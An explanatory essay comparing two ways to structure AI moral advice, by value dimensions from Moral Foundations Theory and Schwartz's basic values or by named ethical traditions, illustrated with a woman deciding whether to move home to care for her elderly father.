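# Value Dimensions or Named Traditions: How to Structure Moral Advice from AI

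## Moral foundations, basic values and named traditions

An AI moral advisor is an AI system that helps a person decide what is right in a particular situation. Some advisors give a single answer, while others present several moral perspectives and leave the decision to the person. An advisor that presents several perspectives needs a way to divide up moral thought. Its designer can divide it by school and religion, so that a Kantian answer appears beside a Confucian or Catholic one. Another option is to use the broad concerns that psychologists measure with questionnaires, such as care, loyalty or security, and give each more or less weight.

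Suppose a woman of forty asks an AI advisor whether she should move back to her home town to look after her father. He is eighty-one, lives alone and has fallen twice since the spring. Her younger brother lives ten minutes from him and has done his shopping and driving for three years. Her employer has just offered her the job she has worked towards for a decade, in a city four hours away by train. Her father has not asked her to come, and she cannot tell whether he is too proud to ask or sincerely wants her to get on with her life. The advisor can present perhaps four perspectives, and its designer must decide beforehand where they come from.

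A named tradition is a school or religion with its own texts, concepts, methods and history of argument, such as Stoicism, Confucianism or Kantian ethics. A Confucian considering the woman's question would start from filial piety, the reverence and care that children owe their parents, and from more than two thousand years of commentary on what that duty includes, even how to disagree with a parent properly. A Kantian would distinguish strict duties from the wider duty to help others, which leaves a person some latitude about whom to help and how much. A utilitarian would compare the effects on everyone concerned, including the brother, and might favour a paid carer if the new salary could cover one. Each tradition provides reasons for a conclusion, and people within it argue about whether those reasons support it.

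A value dimension is a broad concern on which a researcher can score any person or text higher or lower. A Confucian scholar, a Catholic nurse and a teenager with no settled views can all fill in the same form, because nobody has to belong to a tradition to have a score on care or security. The scores of a person, a group or an AI model across the dimensions make up its value profile. An advisor built on dimensions might show the woman how care bears on her question, then loyalty, and so on, or it might give more room to the concerns on which she scores high. Similar tools already exist for comparing language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that scores 33 of these models on 27 dimensions from four lists and lets users weight each dimension. Two of the lists come from social science: Moral Foundations Theory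 and Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Moral Foundations Theory grew out of a dispute about how many kinds of moral concern people have. Its proponents give their own account of that dispute in *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013). Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern field of moral psychology, argued that there was only one kind, justice. He regarded respect for authority and loyalty to the group as a stage that children should outgrow. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that care was a separate concern that could not be derived from justice, and Kohlberg eventually agreed. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, who did his research in Bhubaneswar, India, thought the debate covered only the concerns most developed in the secular West. He proposed that people around the world use one or more of three moral languages: autonomy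 (harm, rights and justice), community (duty, respect and loyalty) and divinity (purity, sanctity and sin).

Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who had worked with Shweder, and Craig Joseph, who studied how ideas of virtue vary between cultures, published the first version of the theory in 2004. They searched anthropology, primate research and earlier psychological theories for concerns that recur in moral codes around the world and that already had an evolutionary explanation. Schwartz's theory was among those they reviewed, so the two are not wholly independent. They used an analogy with taste to guide the search. Cuisines differ enormously because history shapes them, but every cuisine has to please tongues with receptors for the same five tastes. On this analogy, the concerns Haidt and Joseph were looking for correspond to the receptors, and a named tradition corresponds to a cuisine.

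They settled on five foundations. Care concerns suffering and the protection of the vulnerable, which in the woman's case includes her father's falls and his solitude. Fairness concerns cheating and unequal treatment; the obvious example here is her brother, who has done the work alone for three years. Loyalty concerns standing by one's group, in this case the family. Authority concerns respect for legitimate superiors and for tradition, so it covers what a child owes a parent. Purity concerns contamination of the body or the spirit. It has no obvious bearing on her question, though elsewhere it can be part of children's duties. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, recalls Shweder's finding that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death.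 The Brahmins connected the rule with the pollution that death brings.

In moral foundations theory, care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. Political psychologists have long used this division because American liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives tend to score higher on the other three.

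Graham and colleagues describe the foundations as innate, by which they mean "organized in advance of experience". They compare the moral mind to a book, with genes writing the first draft and upbringing in a particular culture revising it. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Mineka and Cook, in which young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes became afraid of a plastic snake after a single viewing of a video showing an adult monkey taking fright at it. A video of an adult taking fright at plastic flowers had no such effect, which suggests that monkeys come ready to learn a fear of snakes but not of flowers. Graham and colleagues think the same probably holds for morals, and that children pick up revenge from role models much more easily than they learn to love their enemies. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't show it, because it tested fear rather than any of the five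 foundations.

The account leaves a great deal to culture. Two societies could start from the same readiness to respect parents, and one could require the eldest son to live with them until they die while the other expects a telephone call on Sundays. The number of foundations is also open. Graham and colleagues expected their list to change, and wrote that there might be 74 foundations, 122, 27 or only five, "but certainly more than one". Haidt had already suggested liberty as a sixth in 2012. Some researchers now measure it with extra questions. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* reports a study with nine liberty items, six about economic and government liberty and three about freedom of lifestyle.

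### The two moral foundations questionnaires

Graham, Haidt and others developed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to measure how strongly a person endorses each foundation. The standard version, in use by July 2008, has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, split equally between two parts. In the relevance part, respondents rate how much various considerations matter to them when they decide whether something is right or wrong. *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* gives as examples whether someone suffered emotionally, which counts towards care, and whether someone conformed to the traditions of society, which counts towards authority. In the judgement part, respondents rate how far they agree with moral statements. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* quotes one that counts towards loyalty, which says that people should be loyal to family members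 even when those relatives have done wrong. Two further items, which are not scored, check whether respondents are paying attention.

Each answer earns from 0 to 5 points. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) includes a self-scoring form, on which the respondent adds up the six answers for each foundation to get five totals between 0 and 30. The form also gives the averages for politically moderate Americans: 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. A set of five such totals is a value profile in the sense defined above.

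Not everyone scores the questionnaire in this way, and a reader who compares published profiles has to check. Some researchers divide each total by six, which gives a score between 0 and 5. Others number the answers from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, do so, and their totals run from 6 to 36. The 1,282 Norwegians in their human sample averaged 26.7 on care, which looks far above the American 20.2. Once one subtracts the six points that come from the numbering, the Norwegian profile becomes 20.7, 21.0, 15.6, 16.0 and 14.0, and resembles the American one closely. (Whether such a comparison between countries is sound even with the same numbering is a separate matter, and a disputed one.)

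The largest change to the list came in 2023, when Atari and colleagues split fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match what each person puts in. They did so in response to critics who said the theory neglected equality, and to research showing that people's sense of proportionality behaves differently from their concern for equality. They stress that the two are not ends of one scale, since a person can want merit rewarded and also want a society with less inequality. The woman might favor equality and think that she and her brother should now share the visits evenly, while he might favor proportionality and think that three years of driving have earned him the larger part of the house.

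The revision came with a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. Its developers wrote 116 candidate items and cut them to 90, then 71, then 50 in trials with people in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then tested these 50 on 3,902 people in 19 populations and kept 36, again six for each foundation. They dropped the relevance part, which had confused some researchers and made the scores less consistent. Respondents now read only statements and rate how well each describes them or their opinions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The score for a foundation is the average of its six answers.

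| Foundation in the MFQ-2 | What the intuitions concern | One of the six items, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical damage to others | People should try to comfort anyone who is having a hard time |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | It is upsetting when some people in the country have far more money |
| Proportionality | Reward in proportion to merit or contribution | A pay rise should reflect the worker's effort |
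| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | Everyone should defend their country when it calls on them |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and defence of tradition | Obeying one's parents is an important virtue |
| Purity | Avoiding contamination and degradation of body and spirit | The body is like a temple with something sacred inside |

A score summarizes only the answers to its six statements, so the items matter as much as the labels. All six equality items in the MFQ-2 are about money, resources or rewards. Someone who believes that brothers and sisters should share the care of a parent, but who does not mind large differences in income, would score low on equality. Two of the six authority items concern parents and elders, so a strong sense of filial duty will tend to raise a person's authority score, as will a liking for strong leaders and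 traditional values. The older MFQ has its family item under loyalty. A designer who wants the woman's profile to show her sense of duty to her father will find parts of it under care, loyalty and authority, but no single score for it.

### Schwartz's basic values

Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, published his theory in 1992 with the wider aim of identifying the basic goals that guide people in everything they do, including morality. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defines values as desirable goals that vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values apply across situations. Honesty can matter at work, at school, in sport and among friends, whereas a norm or an attitude usually concerns a particular act or object. People rank their values and use them as standards for judging actions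 and events. Almost any action serves some values at the expense of others, so the trade-off between them guides what a person does. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve a person's tradition, conformity, security and benevolence values but work against their hedonism, self-direction and stimulation values.

He derived ten values from three things that every human group has to cope with: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of the group. Conformity, for example, is needed because people cannot live together unless they restrain impulses that would hurt others. The table lists the ten values in their order around a circle, so the last value is also next to the first. Its right-hand column gives the finer division that Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later introduced in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*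 (2012).

| Basic value | Central goal | In the nineteen-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (bordering on security) |
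| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal security; societal security |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition; humility (bordering on benevolence) |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
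| Universalism | Understanding and protection of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

The theory's distinctive claim is that the values form a circle. Adjacent values reflect similar motives, and a person can usually pursue them together, while opposite values tend to conflict. Two oppositions summarize the arrangement: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) versus conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) versus self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

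The woman's dilemma is between values that sit almost exactly opposite each other on Schwartz's circle. His own example of a conflict is that seeking success for oneself is likely to get in the way of helping others who need one's help, which describes the choice between the new post and her father fairly well. Tradition and conformity may also favour moving home, since Schwartz includes honouring one's parents and elders among the items that mark conformity. Self-direction favours the city if she has always done what her family expected, but it may favour her father if it is her colleagues who think that moving home would be mad.

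Schwartz compared the circle of values to the continuum of colours, which can be divided in more than one place, and never regarded his ten values as natural units. The nineteen-value version divides the circle more finely. Schwartz and colleagues looked for broad values whose parts behaved differently, such as security. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people's concern for the stability of society strongly predicted whether they thought immigration had bad consequences, but their concern for their own safety did not. A single security score would have hidden this difference. The researchers tested the new division with 6,059 people in ten countries. Anyone who prefers the ten values, or only the four large groups, can combine neighbouring values.

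### Portraits and centred scores

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures people's values without mentioning values to them. It consists of short descriptions of people, matched to the respondent's sex. One describes a person who thinks it is important to be rich and own expensive things, another a person who wants to help those around them. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and the researcher infers their values from these ratings. Schwartz chose this format so that people with little schooling, who had trouble with the abstract words in his earlier survey, could answer easily. He simplified the language until eleven-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

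The European Social Survey, which has interviewed people across Europe every two years since 2002, adopted a version with 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other values. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the scale, recommends reversing the answers first, because the survey codes "very much like me" as 1, and then averaging the answers for each value. Two portraits are little to base a score on, and in GESIS's analysis of the German data the short form can barely distinguish achievement from power, which have an estimated correlation of 0.98. The revised questionnaire for the nineteen values has 57 portraits, three for each value. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave it to four language models in *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models* (2024), and they describe the same order of scoring, averaging the three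 answers and then centring the result.

Centring means subtracting a respondent's average answer to all the portraits from the score for each value:

centred score for a value = average answer to that value's portraits − average answer to all portraits

Suppose the woman's answers to the questionnaire, where 6 is the highest, average 4.2 overall. Her two benevolence answers are 6 and 5, which average 5.5, and her two power answers are 3 and 2, which average 2.5. Her centred score is 5.5 − 4.2 = +1.3 for benevolence and 2.5 − 4.2 = −1.7 for power. Suppose her brother also averages 5.5 on benevolence but marks nearly every portrait as like him, so his overall average is 5.2. His centred score for benevolence is only 5.5 − 5.2 = +0.3, so it hardly stands out among his priorities, even though he rated it as highly as she did.

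Schwartz gives two reasons for the correction. First, people use rating scales differently. Some rate almost everything as important and others keep to the middle, so anyone comparing raw scores would mistake these habits for differences in values. Second, if trade-offs guide behaviour, what matters is how important a value is to a person relative to their other values. But someone who cares intensely about all ten values and someone who cares mildly about all ten both score zero on every value after the correction, so an advisor could not tell them apart from the centred scores alone.

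### Where the two theories part

Schwartz's list includes achievement, hedonism, stimulation and power, which most people would not call moral goals. Someone can want them without thinking that anybody ought to. Moral Foundations Theory does not include them. In the woman's case, the new post counts as achievement on Schwartz's circle, a value with the same standing as benevolence. Among the moral foundations, liberty would cover her freedom to take the job, for those who accept that foundation, but none covers the job's worth to her. An advisor that used the foundations would therefore show her several reasons to go home or to share the burden fairly, but her career would have to be added separately. Traditions disagree about whether ambition should count in a moral decision, and a designer who picks either list partly answers that moral question.

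PVQ and MFQ scores also mean different things. Centred PVQ scores are relative priorities, so one value can rise only if others fall. MFQ scores need not be relative, because in the usual scoring a respondent can reach the maximum on every foundation. According to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives put care and especially equality first, whereas conservatives consider all six foundations important. A conservative's high care score therefore does not show that the person would put care before loyalty when the two conflict.

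Researchers can impose priorities on MFQ scores afterwards. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the MFQ-2 answers of language models with those of Chinese and American people. It first rescaled each respondent's ratings around that respondent's own average, because a general tendency to rate high or low would have distorted the comparison. Doing the same with the five scores of the American moderates above, which average about 17.2, puts care at +3.0, fairness at +3.3, loyalty at −1.2, authority at −0.7 and purity at −4.6. The original profile showed moderate support for all five foundations, while the rescaled one gives care and fairness priority over the other three. An advisor that turned scores into weights would treat loyalty quite differently depending on which profile it used, although both come from the same answers.

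Both theories are descriptive. Graham and colleagues say this of their own project, and write that they are not trying to establish who or what is morally good. They hoped to give people a language for understanding moralities other than their own. Schwartz measures how important people find certain goals, without arguing how important those goals should be. The named traditions each include claims about what a person ought to do, and arguments for those claims. The woman's +1.3 on benevolence means that she ranks the welfare of people close to her above most of her other goals. To conclude from this that she should move home, the advisor would need a further premise, such as that people ought to act on whatever they already value most. A Confucian, a Kantian and a utilitarian would each have reasons to reject that premise.

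## The case for organizing advice by value dimensions

An advisor that gives conditional advice need not assume that people ought to act on whatever they already value most. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose software of this kind in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. The user states her principles, and the advice is what she ought to do if those are her principles. Giubilini and Savulescu reject moral relativism and do not regard all principles as equally good. They start from the observation that people often fall short of standards they already hold. For example, someone who cares about animals may buy the wrong eggs because she has no time in the supermarket to find out how the hens lived, but software could find out for her.

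The idea goes back to *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (Savulescu and Maslen, 2015). Critics had objected to proposals for making people more moral, such as by giving them drugs, arguing that nobody can agree on a single account of right action. Savulescu and Maslen replied that an AI tailored to each user does not need one. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes their scheme at length before criticizing it. The advisor would show the user a list of values and ask her to give each a weight between 0 and 1. A person who cared strongly about not harming others, a bit about the law and not at all about the environment might enter 1, 0.5 and 0. The suggested list has nine entries, including helping others, fairness, close relationships and keeping promises. These are value dimensions, though the list comes from neither Schwartz nor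 Moral Foundations Theory.

One of the nine is maximizing net utility, which a utilitarian regards as the whole of morality. Giubilini and Savulescu likewise treat expected utility, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, as one criterion among several. A strict utilitarian's advisor would consider only expected utility, while other people's advisors would weigh it alongside other criteria, such as religious ones. This approach suits people with mixed outlooks. Someone may think that consequences matter a good deal, that a promise binds even when breaking it would do slightly more good, and that she should go to church on Sundays. If she had to choose among utilitarian, Kantian and Catholic answers, each would combine part of her view with claims she rejects.

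Giubilini and Savulescu add that most people do not think of themselves as utilitarian or Kantian, and that some would not know what the words mean. They still have moral views and can answer questions about them. Schwartz's portraits require no knowledge of moral theory. The proposal also accommodates people who have a tradition. Some users want to be good Catholics but do not know what that requires in a given case, and a Catholic expert could supply the criteria for them.

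### What a common scale makes possible

A designer who presents four traditions has to decide whether to include Confucianism but not Islam, whether Catholics and Lutherans can share a place, and whose version of each tradition to use. A user whose tradition is missing gets no answer from it. Value dimensions don't leave anyone out in this way, because everyone has a score on each one. The designer still has to choose the dimensions, and that choice is not neutral, as the two theories' treatment of ambition shows. But researchers can at least test a list of dimensions against survey answers from many countries, though the results are disputed. It is hard to think of a survey that would settle which four traditions deserve to be included.

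Dimensions also allow comparison, because the same ten scores can describe a woman, the average for her country and the chatbot she consults. Yao and colleagues collect Schwartz scores for countries such as Britain, China and the United States from large social surveys, and their Value Compass platform shows how closely each language model's scores correlate with each country's. A user who knew that her chatbot scored far higher on self-direction than on tradition could discount its advice accordingly. It would be much harder to define a chatbot's distance from Confucianism, since Confucians disagree with one another about so much.

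A designer can also use the scores to look for omissions. Answers to the woman's question about her father, drawn from four traditions, might all discuss what he needs and what she owes him. The answers would look varied, but a table of the values they touched on would have an empty row for self-direction, so the designer would know what to add.

Finally, people who weight values differently, such as the woman and her brother, could use the same advisor. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that users might also share their criteria with partners and close friends, so that the software can consider each other's values in choices that affect them. Their example is booking a restaurant when one's partner is vegetarian. Deciding how to care for a parent seems a better use, because the woman's choice determines how her brother spends his weekends.

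### From a profile to a recommendation

The advisor first has to find out what the user values. Savulescu and Maslen would have it ask her directly for the weights. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that it ask what she considers right in various circumstances, store the answers and work out rules that fit them. It could also use a questionnaire, but the scores would need converting into weights. The woman's centred score of −1.7 for power only indicates a low priority, but used directly as a weight, it would count against any option that gave her more influence. Suppose she instead divides one point among the four values that bear on her decision.

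The advisor next rates each option on each value. In the scheme that Klincewicz quotes, ratings run from −1 (the option fully compromises the value) to +1 (the option fully upholds it). The invented ratings below run from −2 to +2, which doesn't affect which option comes first. The woman can move home, or she can take the new post and arrange paid care near her father.

| Value | Weight | Moving home | Arranging care nearby |
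|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.4 | +2 | +1 |
| Self-direction | 0.3 | −2 | +1 |
| Tradition | 0.2 | +2 | −1 |
| Achievement | 0.1 | −1 | +1 |

To combine the ratings, the advisor multiplies each by the weight of its value and adds up the results:

option score = sum of (weight × rating) over all the values

Moving home: 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5

Arranging care nearby: 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6

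The advisor would recommend arranging care. If the woman swaps the weights of self-direction and tradition, moving home scores 0.9 and arranging care scores 0.4, so the advice reverses. A much smaller change also reverses it. With self-direction at 0.28 and tradition at 0.22, moving home leads by 0.58 to 0.56, and few people know how they weigh their values to within 0.02.

The ratings matter just as much, and the user does not supply them. In the table, paying someone else to look after one's father is rated −1 for tradition. Many people who take tradition seriously would say that a daughter honours her father by finding and paying for a good carer. If the advisor changes that rating to +1, arranging care scores 1.0 and ranks first under both sets of weights. What tradition requires of a daughter is a moral question that the advisor cannot settle from the weight she gives to tradition.

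The ratings can also be combined without adding them. To rank language models on the Value Compass platform, Yao and colleagues allow other rules from welfare economics, including a Rawlsian rule that judges by the lowest score. Applied to the unweighted ratings in the table, this rule would favour arranging care, whose lowest rating is −1, over moving home, whose lowest is −2. Adding and the Rawlsian rule both assume that ratings on different values share a unit, which adherents of many traditions would deny.

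The method has an advantage in the last step, which is explaining the result. *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu, 2022) discusses a system that would advise hospital ethics committees. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing where they come from. If a system states its weights, they can dispute specific ones. A committee might reject the system's advice because it gave too little weight to the patient's welfare, and would then have a reason to offer the patient. In cases with no clearly right answer, the system could show which weights lead to which decision. For the woman, with her other two weights held fixed, the method favors arranging care only if self-direction outweighs tradition by more than about 0.07. Knowing this is probably more useful to her than a recommendation, because it shows her what she has to decide.

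Demaree-Cotton and colleagues are less hopeful about accuracy. A system that learns only from committees' verdicts can at best match the committees. And the trade-offs people accept in easy cases may not hold in hard ones, such as whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. The same doubt applies to an advisor that learns a user's weights from her everyday choices, since how she chooses between restaurants may reveal very little about what she owes her father.

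A designer can also have the advisor present one passage for each value and leave out the total. Under benevolence the woman would read about her father's falls and the relief to her brother, under self-direction about the life she would choose if nobody expected anything of her, and so on, and she would do the weighing herself. This design gives her no recommendation, but she does not need precise numerical weights, and she still reads about the values she ranks low. Yao and colleagues give a reason for caution about totals when they compare models. Values are often incommensurable, which means that they have no common unit, so a single number hides the respects in which two models differ. The woman's options have similar totals, 0.5 and 0.6, but their ratings have opposite signs on three of the four values.

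Giubilini and Savulescu take a middle position. Their advisor would rank the options by how well each meets the user's standards, so the user would at least see that the second option came close.

### Aiming a model at a point in value space

The advisors described so far apply weights to the user's options, but Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Value FULCRA*, apply them to the language model itself. They treat Schwartz's ten values as the axes of a space in which every answer a model gives has a position. They argue that developers usually train models to avoid a list of known risks, such as insults or breaches of privacy, and that such a list cannot cover risks nobody has named yet. Basic values might cover these too. One of their examples is manipulation at work, which existing safety tests did not include but which a reader can still describe in Schwartz's terms.

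To learn where answers lie in the space, the researchers took 2,500 questions written to provoke harmful replies, with two answers to each from various models. GPT-4 labelled each answer five times, using a different prompt each time, on 58 specific items that together make up the ten values. A label of +1 meant that the answer supported the item, −1 that it opposed it and 0 that there was no clear connection. The researchers used the majority label unless the five labels varied too much, in which case three people with master's degrees in psychology decided.

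One question was how much hitmen cost. The first model's answer included a warning that hiring a hitman is illegal and an offer of help to anyone in danger. It scored +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. The second model's answer gave a range of prices. It scored +1 for achievement, apparently because it did what was asked, and −1 for conformity and security.

The next step is to choose a target point in the space, where the model's answers should lie, and train the model to get closer to it. Suppose the target is +1 for conformity, security and benevolence and 0 for everything else. The first answer lies exactly on the target. The second is off by 1 on achievement, 2 on conformity, 2 on security and 1 on benevolence, so its straight-line distance is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 1) = √10, or about 3.2. Yao and colleagues suggest that experts could set the target, a survey could supply a country's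 average values, or a single user could fill in a questionnaire and receive a model fitted to her.

In 2023 they built and tested the part that recognizes values, and only outlined how to train a model towards a target. Their best recognizer agreed with the labels 83.2 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest on stimulation (94.4 per cent) and hedonism (93.5), and much lower on security (71.6) and benevolence (63.0), the value that matters most in the woman's decision. Stimulation and hedonism rarely came up in these answers, so a program could score well on them by marking "no connection" nearly every time. The data still illustrate how dimensions expose gaps. Questions about crime and abuse produced plenty of material on security and very little on pleasure, so anyone building a personal advisor from them could see at once what was missing.

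Another problem with a personal target is that a person's profile covers everything she does, while a good answer needs to address only the values its question involves. If training pulled every answer towards the whole profile, a user who cares about tradition might be given a reply about train times that brings up tradition. It would make more sense to compare a person's profile with a model's average over many answers, which is how Yao and colleagues compared five existing models.

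Their later platform, Value Compass, requires no training. It uses the weights a person gives each value to find the existing model whose scores fit them best. Only experiments with users can show whether people want an advisor that shares their values.

### Users with bad values

An advisor that works from a user's values also works from their prejudices. Klincewicz imagines a white American called John, whose parents, friends and neighbours brought him up to be biased against Chinese people. John sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. If John had the advisor, he would set fairness and benevolence to the maximum, because he cares a great deal about both, or believes he does. The advisor would recommend reporting the officer, and John would ignore it because he thinks Chinese people do not count. If the software lowered his weights to match his conduct,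 he would protest that he is as fair as anyone. Klincewicz concludes that people with such an advisor will behave as they did before.

In this story John's weights are admirable and the advice is correct, but the weights leave out whom he thinks he owes fairness to. Schwartz's values would capture some of this, because they separate benevolence, which concerns people one is close to, from universalism, which concerns everybody. John would presumably score high on the first and low on the second. An advisor could point out the difference but could not make him care about it.

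According to Klincewicz, Savulescu and Maslen reply that they defend pluralism, not relativism. Users may weight the values differently, but common morality still requires some objective standards. Giubilini and Savulescu propose building such standards into the advisor as filters, which a panel of moral experts would help set. For example, the advisor might never recommend killing or stealing. They accept that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, but think this is tolerable as long as users know about it.

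Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that any filter privileges some moral principles over others. A ban on racial discrimination, for instance, could block a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses. The objection is fair, and organizing advice by dimensions still requires a gatekeeper. But this gatekeeper decides less than someone who picks the traditions, because the gatekeeper sets only the outer limits and leaves everything inside them to the user.

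The second reply is that advice based on a person's values can lead her to change them. Giubilini and Savulescu describe a user who wants to be altruistic in the utilitarian way and learns that she ought to give most of her income to charity. She might decide to give a third of it instead of half, or conclude that utilitarianism asks too much and adopt a different view. She would be working toward what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, where a person has adjusted her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. This process requires someone who is bothered by inconsistency, and John, as Klincewicz describes him, is good at explaining it away.

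Klincewicz would rather have the advisor argue with John from Kantian, utilitarian or other ethical theories, though he admits that John would probably still keep his racist beliefs. He expects that John would at least be aware of the conflict and might trust a machine's arguments more than a person's. Neither Klincewicz nor the philosophers he criticizes tested their advisor on anyone, so the dispute rests on what each side finds plausible about people like John.

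Other cases are easier than John's. Klincewicz allows that more information might change what John does if his bias were unconscious. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* lists bias, ignorance and confusion among the most common sources of error in moral judgement, and proposes a method for using AI to avoid them. An advisor that keeps to the user's own values can help with all three. It can do little about values that the user holds knowingly and will not reconsider, unless somebody overrides her. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, finds a similar tension across the whole field. She compares three types of proposal by whether they change people, respect their autonomy and leave room for their own moral skills to develop, and no type satisfies every criterion.

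This objection applies less to the design that has a passage for each value and no total, because that design does not depend on the user's weights. A user who gave universalism a weight of zero would still read what the officer's conduct meant for the man he abused.

### Values that change

Liu and colleagues' main objection is that such an advisor treats a person's morality as fixed. People's values change with experience, sometimes suddenly, as when someone watches the video of George Floyd's murder. A user could update her weights by hand, but only after noticing that her values had changed, and until then she would get advice based on values she no longer held. She could also never enter her true values free of bias, because people partly construct their preferences to fit the situation and the options in front of them. Liu and colleagues find a weighted list of values more realistic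 than a single set of principles, because people do hold competing values, but they think it still treats morality as fixed. They also think it is useful for people's values to vary, because this helps them respond to new situations.

The formula can handle some of this variation. The woman may put her job first while her father is well and put him first after a fall without any change in her weights, because moving home helps him more after the fall and so rates higher on benevolence. It is harder for the formula to handle changes in how she ranks the values, or judgements that shift with the wording of a question. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that many judgements shift in this way.

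In Klincewicz's scheme, the software could adjust the weights to match the user's conduct. If her actions put legality above fairness, the settings would change to do the same. This keeps the profile current, but it also treats lapses as evidence of what she values. A year of missed visits would lower the woman's weight for benevolence, making the advisor more likely to recommend missing more.

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and colleagues concede that earlier proposals, including their own, relied on static values. They suggest a replacement called iSAGE, a language model trained on material the user selects, such as her reflections on ethical topics, her social media posts and records of what she has done. It would use these to infer her values and how they have changed. With each piece of advice, it would list the factors it relied on, the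 weight it gave each and how confident it was, so that she could reject its account of her.

In their example, Alex cares about family and loyalty, calls her parents every week and visits every holiday. She then takes a job with long hours and a lot of travel. From her calendar and email, iSAGE would detect that she is visiting less often and suggest video calls before her next trips. It would also report that career and success have risen in priority relative to family and loyalty over the past year, and leave her to decide whether she wants that.

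So when her conduct departs from the weights, the software leaves them unchanged and shows her the gap. Giubilini and colleagues describe iSAGE as hypothetical, and when they wrote, nobody had tested a language model in this role. They also worry that it could discourage people. Someone who thinks of herself as an environmentalist might give up altogether when she learns how far she falls short. A record of behaviour can also be interpreted in more than one way. If the woman's record showed that she had put work first for ten years, her career might matter most to her, or she might have regretted putting it first ever since her father's first fall. She would have to tell the advisor which was true.

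## The case for keeping whole traditions

An advisor that works from her own values could not tell her whether her career ought to matter most, whichever answer she gave. People who want to keep traditions whole consider this the main fault of the weighted approach. A Confucian or a Catholic might well tell her that she has her priorities wrong, and could give reasons that others have tested on hard cases for centuries.

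Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, apply this idea by proposing a set of AI mentors, each of which would learn from the texts of one wisdom tradition. The mentors might include a virtual Socrates, a virtual Confucius, a virtual Epictetus (the Stoic teacher) and some modern thinkers who disagree with them. Each would argue from its own point of view with the user and potentially with the other mentors. The user would stay in charge, like the editor of a book she was writing with the mentors.

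For the woman deciding about her father, the virtual Confucius might begin with the saying in the *Analects* that people should not travel far while their parents are alive, and that if they do, they should have a definite destination. The virtual Epictetus might agree that she has a duty to look after her father, since Epictetus derived duties from relationships. But it would also tell her that the new post was never a real good, so she loses nothing by declining it. A Confucian could find that inhuman, and the two mentors might debate whether it is acceptable for her to mind giving up the post.

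Volkman and Gabriels think developers could build the mentors one at a time. Other researchers had already proposed a Stoic system and one based on John Rawls's principles of justice. A language model trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett had produced text that experts on Dennett often mistook for his own.

### Why several mentors and not one

The argument against a single neutral machine starts from how little anyone knows about morality. Volkman and Gabriels point out that nobody has a finished morality to install in the machine, and that nobody could check its answers without already knowing the right ones. They cite experiments in which Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have consensual sex once, using contraception. Most people condemned it, and many still did after failing to find a reason. If people understand their own judgements so poorly, an engineer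 can hardly write those judgements down for them.

Supporters of keeping whole traditions think morality has improved so far through argument between people with definite positions, continued across the centuries in books. Science works similarly, with each researcher favouring a hypothesis and rivals finding the mistakes. A machine with no position of its own could not act as either advocate or rival.

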